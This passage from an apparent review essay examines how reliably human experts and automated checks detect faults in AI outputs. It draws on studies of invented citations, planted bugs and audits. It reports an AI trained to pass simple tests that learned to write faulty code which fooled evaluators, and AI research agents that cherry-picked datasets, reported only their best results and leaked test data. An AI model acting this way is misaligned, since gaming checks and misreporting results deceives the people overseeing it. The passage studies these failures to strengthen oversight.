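Automated checks can find faults that readers miss. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 AI-invented citations in papers that passed expert review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. An invented citation can look as plausible as a real one, so evaluators who only read the text may have a d′ close to 0. Looking up the cited paper in a database separates real citations from invented ones almost perfectly. This raises d′ only for invented citations, because the lookup can't show whether a real paper supports the claim.

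The same limit applies to code. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could run programs, but they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The researchers had trained the model to pass the two simplest tests in a larger set, and it learned to write faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' tests. Once a model has been trained to pass a test, passing it is weaker evidence that a program is free of faults the test doesn't cover, so evaluators need some tests that the model has not been trained to pass.

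Some faults violate a rule that doesn't appear in the output. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs such as an insurance calculation that always assumed a 365-day year when the contract required the actual number of days. Without a specification, AI reviewers caught from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. These rates are very uncertain because each experiment used only five functions. A human reviewer who didn't know the rule would face the same problem.

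Records of how a model did its work can help for a similar reason. Luo and colleagues found that AI systems doing research sometimes chose favourable datasets, reported only their best results or let test data leak into training. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) explains that these faults are easy to overlook in the finished paper and that finding them required the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that, on a balanced set of cases, audits based only on the manuscript were 53.7% accurate, compared with 81.5% for audits that also used records of the work. If the audits had no response bias, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.2 and 1.8, a much larger difference than any lesson on AI fakes produced.

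### Planting known errors

Organisations can test their evaluators by mixing outputs already known to be sound or faulty into the normal work. Each evaluator has to judge many of both kinds. With 50 of each, the 95% confidence interval around a d′ of 1 is about ±0.5, and with 200 of each it is still about ±0.26.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test whether people checked an AI assistant's work. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they analysed 26 of these errors that could be verified from the videos. The experts' agreement ratings separated the planted errors from correct AI scores with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.05.

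The AI's commentary also reduced the experts' average error against the reference scores from 0.87 to 0.73. But a researcher had consulted that commentary when setting those scores, which may exaggerate the benefit. The experts received a general warning that the assistant could be wrong but weren't told about the planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback on such errors would improve their discrimination.

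The visual search experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that training might help evaluators, although mainly with faults they have seen before. But in the hospital phishing trial, lessons after simulated attacks barely reduced failures.

Planted errors also make faults more common, so evaluators may become more suspicious and reject more sound work. Checking how often they reject outputs known to be sound would show whether this had happened.

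### Would experts with enough time do better?

Many of the weakest results come from people who had little time or no specialist knowledge. Organisations can hire better evaluators, give them more time and let them consult other sources. Low d′ scores among crowd workers therefore don't show that human evaluation fails in general.

Some expert results are much better. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test in which researchers inserted errors into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3%, while less senior doctors caught 80.0% and GPT-4 82.7%. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

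These figures don't include false alarms, and some of the radiology errors were spelling mistakes or left-right mix-ups, which are easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong argument. The primary care doctors who missed most errors in AI-drafted messages were also experts, as were the teachers in Dong and colleagues' study. The teachers' d′ of about 1 was well above chance but would still leave many errors undetected. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators knew Python and could run the code, yet their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model's training.

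Mathematics offers more favourable conditions. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), qualified judges graded AI-written proofs, with a reference solution where one existed. They could decline any proof they didn't understand, and they marked fewer than 3% as uncertain. They also said AI summaries of possible problems helped them find errors. But the judges' confidence and their sense of being helped don't measure d′. To measure it, researchers would need to compare the judges' verdicts with a more reliable check, such as a formal proof that a computer can verify.

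Extra time helps most when evaluators can use it to gather independent evidence. But in a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched GPT-4's long answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Knowing the subject can help people choose better sources, but it doesn't always give them the facts they need. *For the record* points out that omissions are especially hard to find in AI-generated medical notes, because nothing in the text looks wrong. A doctor who was at the consultation may remember the missing symptom, while an equally skilled doctor who has only the note would need the recording.
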